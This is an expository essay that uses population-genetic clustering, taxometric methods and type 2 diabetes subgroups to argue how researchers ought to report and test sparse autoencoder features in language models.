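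Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005), in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, replied with 993 markers and 367,220 runs of STRUCTURE, varying one aspect of the design at a time. The number of markers and the number of people strongly affected how clearly individuals fell into single clusters, while the geographic spread of the sample had little effect. With 100 people and 20 markers, as in the first comparison, more evenly spread samples even tended to give slightly clearer clusters. They noted that STRUCTURE typically gives everyone equal shares of each cluster when it has too little data, so equal shares are weak evidence for a gradient.

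Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that human genetic variation contains gradients, and used the following equation to explain how it can contain clusters as well:

genetic distance = 0.0032 + 0.0049D + 0.0153B

Genetic distance is measured by F_st, which reflects how much two populations differ in allele frequencies. D is the geographic distance between them in thousands of kilometres, and B is 1 if the route between them crosses an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara, and 0 otherwise. Two populations 4,000 km apart have a predicted genetic distance of 0.023 without a barrier and 0.038 with one. Crossing a barrier adds as much genetic distance as about 3,100 km of travel without one. However, geographic distance alone accounted for 69% of the variation in genetic distance, and adding barriers raised this only to 73%. Rosenberg and colleagues called the jumps small and said that their evidence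 should not be taken as support for any particular concept of "biological race".

The reply makes a good case that the clusters reflect real, small discontinuities. But all its samples came from the same collection of people, so choosing them more evenly couldn't fill the collection's gaps. It had, for example, no native people from north of Mexico, and Serre and Pääbo noticed that the apparent break between East Asians and Native Americans fell exactly in that gap. The choice of K also remained unsettled. Of ten runs at K = 6 with the larger data set, the run with the highest likelihood divided Native Americans into two clusters, while the other nine separated a cluster roughly like the Kalash one.

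### Why some groups get their own colour

Lawson and colleagues show how much a sample dominated by one region can affect the results. Friedlaender and colleagues had added many people from Melanesia to a worldwide data set to study Melanesians in detail. At K = 2, one cluster represented Papua New Guinea, the other represented Africa and western Eurasia, and East Asians appeared as mixtures of the two. In another analysis, they kept only the Melanesians, some East Asians and one European population, the French. The French appeared to be a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians from K = 2 to K = 9, and got their own cluster only at K = 10.

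With few colours available, the program uses them where they explain the most variation in the sample. Large groups are likely to get their own colour, and so are groups whose allele frequencies have changed a lot by chance (genetic drift), which happens fastest in small populations. The program then describes the remaining groups as mixtures. It can describe an ancient person as a mixture of modern populations that did not exist when that person was alive.

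Ancestry that everyone shares equally doesn't show up. People outside Africa have a few percent Neanderthal ancestry, but the programs give it no colour because it doesn't distinguish these people from one another.

*Enhancements to the ADMIXTURE algorithm for individual ancestry estimation* (Alexander and Lange, 2011) added a procedure to help choose K. The software hides some of the genetic data, predicts it with different values of K, and compares the errors. The K that predicts best needn't be the number of populations that once existed. Lawson and colleagues argue that real data never have a true K. Populations can change gradually across a region, contain smaller populations, or split and merge at different times. Looking at several values of K shows which groupings are fragile, but Lawson and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to find a plot that confirms what one already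 believed.

### Three histories with the same bar plot

Lawson and colleagues then simulated three histories and ran ADMIXTURE on each with K = 11. In all three, the bars for population P2 looked almost the same, with about half in the colour of P1, a smaller part in the colour of P3, and the rest in the colour of P4.

- **Recent admixture:** P2 formed 15 generations ago, with 50% of its ancestry from P1, 35% from P3 and 15% from P4. The bar plot is correct.
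- **Ghost admixture:** Half of P2's ancestry came from P1 and half from a population that nobody sampled, whose closest relative was P3. P3 and P4 contributed nothing.
- **Recent bottleneck:** P1 and P2 split recently without any mixing, and P1 then shrank to a small number of people. Drift made P1 distinctive, so the program gave it a colour and described P2, its less changed sister, as partly P1 and partly other groups.

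To distinguish these histories, Lawson and colleagues wrote a program called badMIXTURE, which uses information that the bar plot leaves out. For each stretch of a person's DNA, other software finds the most closely related person in the sample. A person's palette is the share of their genome that matches each population. If the bar plot describes a real, recent mixture, each person's palette should be an average of the source populations' palettes, weighted by the lengths of the colours in that person's bar. The program finds the source palettes that fit best, then calculates the residuals, or differences between the real and predicted palettes.

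In the recent mixture, a member of P2 has the same source as a member of P1 50% of the time at any place in the genome, but the same source as another member of P2 only 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 39.5% of the time. People in a recently mixed population should therefore, unusually, not be especially closely related to each other. In the other two histories, members of P2 match one another much more often than the mixture model predicts, which leaves a clear pattern in the residuals that is absent in the true mixture. The residuals don't separate the ghost history from the bottleneck very well, but the estimated source palettes differ between them.

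ADMIXTURE plots of the Ari people of Ethiopia showed blacksmiths in a single colour and cultivators as a mixture, and two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. One team suggested that the blacksmiths might descend from people who lived there before farming. Van Dorp and colleagues later found that both groups had a common origin and that the blacksmiths had gone through a population bottleneck, probably because the community had marginalised them.

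The same check can also support a result. An ADMIXTURE analysis of 19 groups in India found four ancestral components, but the residuals were large. When Lawson and colleagues allowed for recent drift within each group, the four components remained distinct. The bar plot had shown the Paniya as the only unmixed representatives of one component, but after this adjustment they no longer looked like its purest members.

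Naming a colour after a present-day group can make these mistakes worse, because readers may assume that group was the original source. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that researchers not use race as a proxy for human genetic variation. It also advised them to explain how and why they chose their labels, and not to treat populations as uniform, sharply separate or unchanging. Better labels would make the plots less misleading, but P2 would still look like a mixture in the bottleneck history.

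### The same standard for sparse autoencoders

An SAE's training text corresponds to the sample of people in a genetic study, and its dictionary size to K, the number of ancestry components. A researcher who reports features should therefore provide much the same information as a geneticist who reports ancestry.

| What to report | In a study of ancestry | In a study with an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling frame | Whom the researchers sampled, where, and how many from each group | Which texts supplied the activations, and in what proportions |
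| Several values of K | Which groups keep their colours as K changes | Which features remain as the dictionary grows |
| The fit | The residuals for each group | The reconstruction error for each kind of text as well as the average |
| Rival histories | Whether drift or an unsampled population could produce the same bars | Whether the text or a distributed computation could produce the same feature |

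The sampling frame clearly affects SAEs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared these with SAEs of the same size from Google's Gemma Scope collection, which Google had trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and their features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis, were more specific than Gemma Scope's medical features. The language models were the same, so the difference in features doesn't reflect a difference in what the models had learned.

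This sample also covers a narrow range of medical text, since about 183,000 of its 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions. A feature from such a dictionary could respond to how examiners write about a disease, and might behave differently on a doctor's notes.

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for patterns in the SAEs' errors. Engels and colleagues had found in 2024 that a linear formula could predict much of an SAE's error from the activation, which suggests that the SAE had missed some features. The medical SAEs left less of this predictable error. But error can be predictable even when no features are missing. If an SAE had every feature but rebuilt each activation at 90% of its proper size, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation, and a linear formula could predict it perfectly.

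### What more data can fix

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and very close with 25 million. More data did not consistently improve the scores for feature descriptions.

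The features themselves took much longer to settle. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, after 5 million training tokens only 2% of features closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million, and after 50 million tokens 29% did. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would probably differ too, as Paulo and Belrose's SAEs did when only the seed changed, so the 29% should be compared with a ceiling below 100%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, provided that there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data doesn't guarantee either condition.

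More text of the same kind also doesn't make a rare concept more prominent. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, 500 million tokens contain about 50 examples and 5 billion contain about 500, but its share of the average training loss stays the same. A dictionary with a limited number of features will still tend to use them for more common patterns. Changing the mix of text can help. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which specialised sampling and a training objective that emphasises difficult examples improved access to rare concepts.

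Changing the mix of a sample also has drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to differ as much as possible. At the same budget, the random samples gave better reconstruction, while the diverse samples gave better scores for feature descriptions in 79% of comparisons. The better sample depends on the purpose, just as a sample with many Melanesians was good for studying Melanesia but misleading about the French.

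### Features missing from a dictionary

A researcher who searches a dictionary for a concept and finds nothing can't safely conclude that the network doesn't represent it. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several reasons why a search may fail. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the dictionary's design may exclude the right kind of structure, the training text may contain too few examples, or the encoder may fail to activate a suitable feature. An existing feature can also be inactive when its concept is present because a more specific feature already represents that concept, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a general "medicine" feature might be inactive on "aspirin" if the aspirin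 feature's direction already includes the information that aspirin is a medicine.

Something present throughout the data can also be missing from the results, as Neanderthal ancestry was from the bar plots. If a direction had the same strength on every token of the training text, the SAE could include it in the constant c that the decoder adds to each reconstruction, without needing a feature for it. A dictionary trained only on English text might therefore have no feature for English. Similarly, a dictionary could lack a feature for a tendency that affected all of a model's answers equally.

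A researcher can test whether the network has the information by asking it questions that require the concept, or by training a classifier directly on its activations. If either test succeeds, the network has the information despite the missing feature. Failure is less informative, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that the classifier can't read.

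## Deciding between separate types and continuous variation

Geneticists argued about whether people fall into clusters or along gradients, and psychologists ask a similar question about diagnoses. People with autism, for example, might be a distinct type or at one end of a range that includes everyone. The answer affects what researchers look for, because a distinct type may have a specific cause, while a continuous trait is more likely to have many small causes. It matters less for treatment, since doctors can set a useful threshold on a continuous measure such as blood pressure.

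Clustering alone can't show whether data contain separate types or vary continuously. If k-means with two clusters is run on a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it splits the data at zero and puts the centres at about −0.80 and 0.80. The clusters explain 0.80² = 64% of the variance, although there are no groups. If the data instead came from two equally common types, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with means 2 apart, the two clusters would explain 68%, only slightly more. A histogram wouldn't help much either, because the types overlap so much that they form a single flat-topped hump.

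### Meehl's method

Paul Meehl suspected that people vulnerable to schizophrenia are a distinct type, which he called a taxon. To test such ideas, he and his colleagues developed taxometric methods, which examine how the relation between some indicators changes across levels of another. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviews the later record of these methods.

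One of them, MAXCOV (maximum covariance), uses the fact that mixing two types creates a correlation. Two symptoms may be unrelated within each type, but if members of one type score higher on both, the symptoms will go together in a mixed group. The covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, is:

covariance = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

Here p is the proportion of the group that belongs to one type, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the types' average scores on the two symptoms. The analyst proceeds as follows:

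1. Take at least three indicators, such as scores for odd beliefs, unusual perceptions and social withdrawal, and sort people by one of them.
2. Divide the sorted people into narrow intervals.
3. Calculate the covariance of the other two indicators within each interval.
4. Plot these covariances in order, then repeat the procedure with each of the other indicators as the one that sorts people.

Suppose the two types differ by 2 standard deviations on every indicator. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1.0 in an interval with equal numbers of each type, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36 in an interval where one type makes up only 10%. It approaches zero where almost everyone belongs to the same type, so the curve has a peak.

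A single normally distributed dimension can produce indicators with the same variances and correlations as these two types, so a factor analysis would return the same loadings in both cases. But with a single dimension, people vary along it by the same amount within every narrow interval of one indicator, so the covariance of the other two is 0.5 in every interval and the curve is flat.

MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut) needs only two indicators. The analyst sorts people by their scores on one indicator and cuts the list at many points. At each cut, the analyst subtracts the average score on the other indicator for people below the cut from the average for people above it. If there are two types, the difference is greatest at the cut that separates them best. If there is a single dimension, the difference is smallest in the middle and grows towards the ends, because an extreme cut isolates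 people with extreme scores.

The table compares the two cases, with equally common types and distances measured in standard deviations within a type.

| Calculation | Two types | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two indicators | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of one indicator explained by two k-means clusters | 68% | 64% |
| MAXCOV, interval in the middle | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MAXCOV, interval 1.1 from the middle | 0.36 | 0.50 |
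| MAMBAC, cut in the middle | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| MAMBAC, cut 2 above the middle | 1.07 | 1.43 |

Psychologists also use MAXEIG, which extends MAXCOV to more indicators by replacing the covariance with an eigenvalue, and L-Mode, which checks whether the distribution of people's estimated factor scores has more than one peak. Meehl wanted several procedures to agree before anyone claimed a taxon. But researchers usually judged the curves by eye, and curves from real data are rarely as clear as those in the example.

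### Comparing the curves with simulated data

In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a more systematic way to read the curves. The analyst creates two artificial populations, one with two types and one in which people vary along a single dimension. Both copy features of the real data, such as the skewness of each indicator and the correlations between them. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, a study of German adolescents, used 100,000 artificial people in each population. It drew 100 samples from each population, each the size of the real sample, and ran every taxometric procedure on them.

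The analyst then measures the typical distance between the real curve and each kind of simulated curve. The comparison curve fit index, or CCFI, combines the two distances:

CCFI = distance from dimensional curve / (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

If the real curve is 0.02 from the dimensional curve and 0.06 from the categorical one, the index is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, values above 0.55 favour types, and researchers treat anything in between as ambiguous. In simulations by Ruscio's group, averaging the index across several procedures gave the right answer 99.4% of the time.

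The dimensional population provides a null test for types, like the single cloud of data points that Dinga and colleagues used to test the depression biotypes. To test for continuous variation instead, the categorical population serves as the null.

### The record of taxometric studies

Haslam and colleagues collected 502 taxometric findings from 279 articles. Researchers favoured types in 57.8% of the 185 findings made without the index. Of the 317 findings with the index, 16.7% favoured types, 75.7% favoured a dimension and 7.6% were ambiguous. After adjusting for topic, Haslam and colleagues report that studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion, though this figure only makes sense as an odds ratio.

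The change is clearest for Meehl's own hypothesis, which concerned schizotypy, a set of traits such as magical thinking and social withdrawal that psychologists associate with vulnerability to schizophrenia. Of the 33 findings on schizotypy obtained without the index, 29 favoured a type, compared with only 1 of the 11 obtained with it. The studies also differed in their researchers, participants and questionnaires, so the method may not explain the whole reversal. But an earlier review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012), had also found that categorical results were becoming less common in newer studies.

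The 2020 meta-analysis divided the findings that used the index into 17 areas, and none clearly favoured types. Mental disorders did not look significantly more categorical than normal personality and other everyday differences. Haslam and colleagues then searched for individual exceptions. To qualify, an exception needed categorical findings from at least two research groups and more findings for types than against them. The seven that qualified were alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex.

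Biological sex is a useful check that the method can find a known category. The evidence for the six psychological candidates is much thinner. Four findings on pedophilia supported a separate type and three didn't, and most of the other candidates had only one replication.

### Merged samples

Autism may be on the list partly because of how researchers chose their samples. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. The studies of ADHD and language impairment as whole disorders favoured dimensions, while those of autism mostly favoured a type. But every study of autism as a whole disorder definitely or probably combined people recruited in different ways, such as clinic patients and volunteers from the general population. This can leave a gap in the middle of a continuous range, like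 the sampling gaps that Serre and Pääbo blamed for the continental clusters.

Toffalini and colleagues simulated this problem with a single normally distributed trait and three indicators. They gave a diagnosis to the top 1% of people, then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who all had the diagnosis. Although the trait was continuous, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80 in 1,000 repetitions.

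In the real studies, 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected merging favoured types, compared with 8 of the other 54. Most of the autism analyses are in the merged group, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of merging from a real difference between autism and ADHD. Haslam and colleagues found no clear effect of merged samples across the wider literature, perhaps because most of those samples were less extreme than the simulated one. Still, the simulation shows that merging alone could produce the autism results. Toffalini and colleagues identify only one relatively unbiased result favouring an autism type, from a secondary analysis of siblings without a diagnosis.

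The simulation also gives reason to doubt the index itself. With 2,000 people from the general population and no merging, the median index was an ambiguous 0.47, and the middle 95% of values ran from 0.40 to 0.58. Some samples from a single dimension would therefore have passed the threshold for types. Toffalini and colleagues think this probably happened because the indicators were strongly correlated even among people without a diagnosis. MAXCOV works best when indicators are nearly unrelated within each type.

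### Skewed indicators, small groups and other alternatives

Skewed indicators can also make continuous variation look like a separate type. Most people score zero on a question about hearing voices, so answers to such questions vary and covary mainly at the high end. A MAXCOV curve will then rise to the right, as it would if a rare type existed. It helps to compare this curve with one from simulated dimensional data with the same skew, which will also rise, showing that skew alone can produce the pattern.

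Small groups cause the opposite error, in which a real type looks like continuous variation. If one type makes up 5% of the population in the earlier example, the MAXCOV peak moves to about half a standard deviation above that type's average. In a sample of 600 people, only about 13 would score beyond the peak, so its far side would be hard to see. Haslam and colleagues doubt that small groups explain the many dimensional findings. The average index for mental disorders was nearly the same in community samples (0.41) as in clinical ones (0.40), where people with the disorders are much more common.

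A more basic limit is that the index compares only two possibilities. Distances of 0.20 and 0.60 give the same value, 0.25, as distances of 0.02 and 0.06, although neither simulated curve fits well in the first case. There might be three types, or two types whose members also vary in severity. With a given set of indicators, a low index is evidence against two distinct types, but better indicators might still separate them.

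Mixture models allow more possibilities. A Gaussian mixture model assumes that the data come from k groups, each with a normal distribution, and estimates the size, centre and spread of each group. The analyst fits the model with one group, two groups and so on, and compares the results with a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of people and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. In this form a lower score is better, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its added parameters. The models can include three or four types and can let people vary within each.

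The weakness of these models is that they assume normal distributions. If a single group has a skewed distribution, two normal curves will usually fit it better than one, and the criterion will favour two groups. A common variant assumes that the indicators are unrelated within each group, so it may need several groups to approximate a single dimension. These models also give wrong results on merged samples. In Toffalini and colleagues' merged data, the two-group model scored better on the criterion by a median of 549 points. In the unmerged data, the one-group model, which was correct, scored better by about 30.

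### Circles of weekdays and months

Researchers who study neural networks also have to decide between types and continua, because an SAE can split a continuous structure, called a feature manifold, into separate features. A feature manifold can be a curve or surface in activation space, and nearby points on it are supposed to have similar meanings.

The best-known examples are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE features with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. Experiments that changed the activations indicated that Mistral 7B and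 Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions that involve adding days or months.

A flat shape in two dimensions might still be just two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore defined a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes can split it in either of two ways:

- **Into independent parts.** Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one gives no information about the other.
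- **Into parts that are never active together.** Breeds of dog might each have their own direction, with only one active at a time.

They measured how close a shape comes to each kind of split. For independence, they rotated the axes and recorded the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other. The coordinates of a circle aren't independent, because a point as far to the right as possible must have a height of zero. For parts that are never active together, they looked for the narrow straight band that covers the largest share of the points. On both measures, the weekday circle was harder to split than typical groups of features.

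These measures test whether a structure needs more than one dimension, not whether it is continuous. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon could score well on both, even if nothing in the network corresponded to the points between them.

### Cutting a curve into many features

The sparsity penalty favors splitting a circle into many SAE features because each extra feature lowers the penalty a little, even though the circle is still one structure. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has four features, pointing up, down, left and right. Representing a point halfway between up and right takes both features at a strength of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41α. The penalty for the worst-placed points falls to 1.08α with eight evenly spaced features and 1.01α with 24.

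Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that dozens of features could lower the loss before it levelled off. They call this tiling. They worry that a large dictionary might use most of its features on a few common manifolds and miss rare concepts. In one simulation, the most common item was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off features. A dictionary with 100 million features then covered only 3 million of the items.

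Their model depends on two rates. The frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(1+α), where α is now a rate and not the penalty weight, and the loss on a manifold covered by n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of N features discovers a number of items proportional to:

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would discover only about five times as many items. These values are plausible but very uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. α could be about 0.5 to 0.7 if the features in Gemma Scope correspond one-to-one to the items in the network.

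However, tiling stopped when the artificial activations varied in intensity as well as direction, as real ones often do. The SAEs then used only about two features per dimension, or about four for a circle, which spans two dimensions. This is probably because a threshold high enough to restrict a feature to a small arc at one intensity lets it become active over a wider arc at a higher intensity. In the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues checked, few features pointed in almost the same direction as another, which is evidence against large-scale tiling in those SAEs. Michaud and colleagues leave open how often tiling happens in practice.

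Even when only a few features represent a curved concept like those Bhalla and colleagues studied, interpreting each feature separately could make one continuous quantity look like several concepts. A researcher can check for this by plotting activations using only a group of similar features, as Engels and colleagues did. But a smooth-looking curve can also mislead, because the space between the observed points may have no meaning.

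### Testing the weekday circle for gaps

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring or seven separate states arranged in a ring. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations from many sentences for each day, then drew a smooth curve through the seven averages.

Gupta and colleagues first moved the activation along this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on the output. Each step changed the output little near a day and much more between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they had moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, which leaves few later layers to turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Part of the step-like pattern came from the separate output words for the days, since the pattern weakened but did not disappear when Gupta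 and colleagues excluded those words.

They also tested whether the space between two days could represent something, such as the time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" and "late evening" moved the activation slightly towards a neighbouring day. In sentences that gave a clock time, the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from sentences with early and late times, moved it by one to two hours.

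The other candidate was uncertainty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the direction of one day. As the two days became closer to equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removed any effect of the context that was the same for all seven days. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. In taxometric terms, the contexts had hidden the types by adding variation within each one.

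This is good evidence against reading the whole ring as a continuous scale. The web text result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers took each activation at the weekday word itself, and there are only seven such words. The uncertainty test is stronger, since they took the activations at the end of the sentence, where the model could have represented something between two days. But weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not apply to colour or temperature. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a network normally produces.

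### Taxometric tests on activations

None of these three studies ran MAXCOV or another taxometric procedure on activations, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has. To do so, a researcher could choose several directions related to one concept, measure the activations along each on many tokens, and compare the resulting taxometric curves with simulated ones. Small groups would be less of a problem than in psychology, because researchers can collect millions of tokens. Skew would be a bigger problem if the indicators were SAE features, since most features are zero on most tokens.

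The choice of text would matter most. Researchers studying how a model represents truth often collect clearly true and clearly false statements. Activations from these statements could form two groups even if the model represented truth as a matter of degree, just as merging patients with healthy volunteers can make a continuous trait look like a type. A fair test would also need doubtful and partly true statements, in roughly the proportions found in ordinary text.

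## Comparing components with simpler predictors: subtypes of type 2 diabetes

Even if patients vary continuously, dividing them into types could help doctors predict who will become seriously ill. But the measurements used to define the types might predict this just as well. A researcher who claims that a component is useful should therefore show that it adds something to the best simple predictor built from the same data. Diabetes researchers have made this comparison in thousands of patients.

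### Five groups of Swedish patients

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Most other patients get the diagnosis type 2, although they differ widely in age, weight and complications. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, looked for subtypes among 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in Scania, a county in southern Sweden. They used six variables:

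- antibodies that indicate an immune attack on the insulin-producing cells
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
- HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months
- an estimate of how well the insulin-producing cells work
- an estimate of insulin resistance, meaning how weakly the body responds to insulin

Patients with the antibodies formed one group. The researchers standardised the other five variables and ran k-means with four clusters on the remaining patients, separately for men and women. To check stability, they resampled the data 2,000 times and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patients in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in at least one. If two versions had 100 patients each and shared 90, their similarity would be 90/110 = 0.82. The average similarity was above 0.8 for every cluster.

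| Group | Share of patients | Typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Has the antibodies, fairly young, makes little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Similar, but without the antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | Overweight, responds poorly to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | Obese, but without marked insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older, with only modest abnormalities |

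The groups differed in their rates of some complications. After adjusting for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant group developed moderately severe kidney disease at more than three times the rate of the age-related group. In an older Swedish registry with about 11 years of follow-up, the insulin-resistant group's rate of kidney failure was almost five times as high. Early signs of eye disease were most common in the insulin-deficient group, with odds 1.6 times those of the age-related group. Rates of heart disease and stroke did not differ significantly after the same adjustment.

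Ahlqvist and colleagues hoped that doctors could use the groups to treat high-risk patients earlier. They did not claim that the groups were diseases with different causes or the best way to classify patients.

### Similar groups, changing members

Other researchers have repeatedly found these groups. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review, counted 22 studies that found the four groups without antibodies and 12 that confirmed links with outcomes such as complications and death. The groups' proportions vary widely. In *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes*, a study of 541 Ghanaians, 73% of patients were in the obesity-related group, compared with 22% in Sweden. The groups found also depend on the variables chosen. According to *Phenotypic and genetic classification of diabetes*, adding HDL cholesterol split the age-related group in two, and an Indian study that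 used different variables or methods found a further group with both insulin deficiency and insulin resistance.

This recurrence is weaker evidence for types than it seems, because the measures are correlated in similar ways in most populations. In *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021) ran k-means on 114,231 Swedish patients, using nine variables, only three of them from the original list. Four clusters again looked broadly like the published groups. But the researchers also simulated a single group with the same correlations, and adding clusters improved the fit in much the same way as in the real data. Neither the real nor the simulated data pointed to a particular number of clusters.

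A group can also recur while its members change. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, found similar groups in a large drug trial. But when they reassigned the same patients using the original Swedish cluster centres, only 58% stayed in the same group. A doctor who wants to tell a patient which group she belongs to needs both methods to put her in the same one.

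Patients also move between groups over time. Li, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups*, followed 9,199 Dutch and Scottish patients divided into five slightly different groups. When they repeated the clustering over eight years, an average of 53% of patients moved to another group. When they kept the original cluster centres, 77% of the insulin-resistant group in Scotland stayed in it throughout, but only 8% of the insulin-deficient group did.

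*Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease*, a Japanese study that compared the group assignments of 3,952 patients about five years apart, found a very different pattern. In the insulin-deficient group, 74% of patients stayed in that group, compared with only 31% in the insulin-resistant group. The Scottish figure for insulin resistance may be too high, because Li and colleagues had no follow-up measurements of C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production that helped define the group, and assumed that it stayed constant.

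Some patients change groups because their treatment is working, since high HbA1c defines the insulin-deficient group and treatment lowers HbA1c. Li and colleagues found that the risk of complications depended more on a patient's current group than on the original one. This is easier to explain if the groups describe a patient's present condition than if they are fixed types of disease.

### Prediction from ordinary measures

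Dennis and colleagues tested the groups in data from two trials, ADOPT and RECORD, each of which had randomly assigned more than 4,000 patients to different diabetes drugs. They compared predictions based on the groups with predictions based on measures that any diabetes clinic would record. Lugner and colleagues made the same comparison for deaths and cardiovascular disease, such as heart attacks and strokes, in the Swedish register.

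The table gives two measures of accuracy. R² is the share of variation that a model explains. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model predicts a higher risk for the patient who becomes ill or dies first, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Outcome | Measure of accuracy | Groups | Simple measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood glucose, ADOPT | R² | 0.08 | 0.09 (age at diagnosis) |
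| Chronic kidney disease, ADOPT | Concordance | 0.58 | 0.90 (kidney function at the start) |
| Response to each drug, ADOPT | R² | 0.15–0.20 | 0.32–0.35 (age, sex, BMI, HbA1c) |
| Death, Swedish register | Concordance | 0.66 | 0.77 (nine measures) |
| Cardiovascular disease, Swedish register | Concordance | 0.66 | 0.77 (the same nine) |

The kidney result is the most striking but not the fairest comparison, because the grouping did not use kidney function. The researchers defined kidney disease as a fall in kidney function below a threshold, so a patient who started just above it needed only a small decline to count as having the disease. After adjusting for kidney function at the start, they found no evidence that the groups differed in risk. But only 80 patients in ADOPT developed the disease, too few to exclude a moderate difference. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not know how many of their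 patients already had kidney disease at diagnosis, so part of their result may have reflected existing damage.

The comparison for death is fairer because Lugner and colleagues used the same nine measures to form the clusters and to make the direct prediction. The concordance was 0.66 with either four or seven clusters.

Dennis and colleagues separately tested how useful each kind of model was for choosing the best drug. They fitted the models in ADOPT and used them to predict how each patient in RECORD would do on each drug. Some RECORD patients had, by chance, received the drug that a model predicted would work best or one almost as good, while others had received a worse one. If a model is good for choosing drugs, the patients who received the better drugs should have lower HbA1c over the next three years. The difference was 1.8 mmol/mol for the model using the groups and 3.9 mmol/mol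 for the model using age, sex, BMI and HbA1c.

This is good evidence against using the groups to choose among these drugs. But the trials did not include several newer classes of drug, and almost all the patients were white.

### Why grouping loses information

In the previous section's example, two clusters explained 64% of the variance of a single normally distributed measure. If such a measure correlates with an outcome at 0.5, it explains 25% of the outcome's variance. Replacing the measure with a split into a lower and an upper half reduces this to 0.64 × 25% = 16%, because the split treats patients just above and just below the cut as different, and a patient just above the cut as the same as one with an extreme value.

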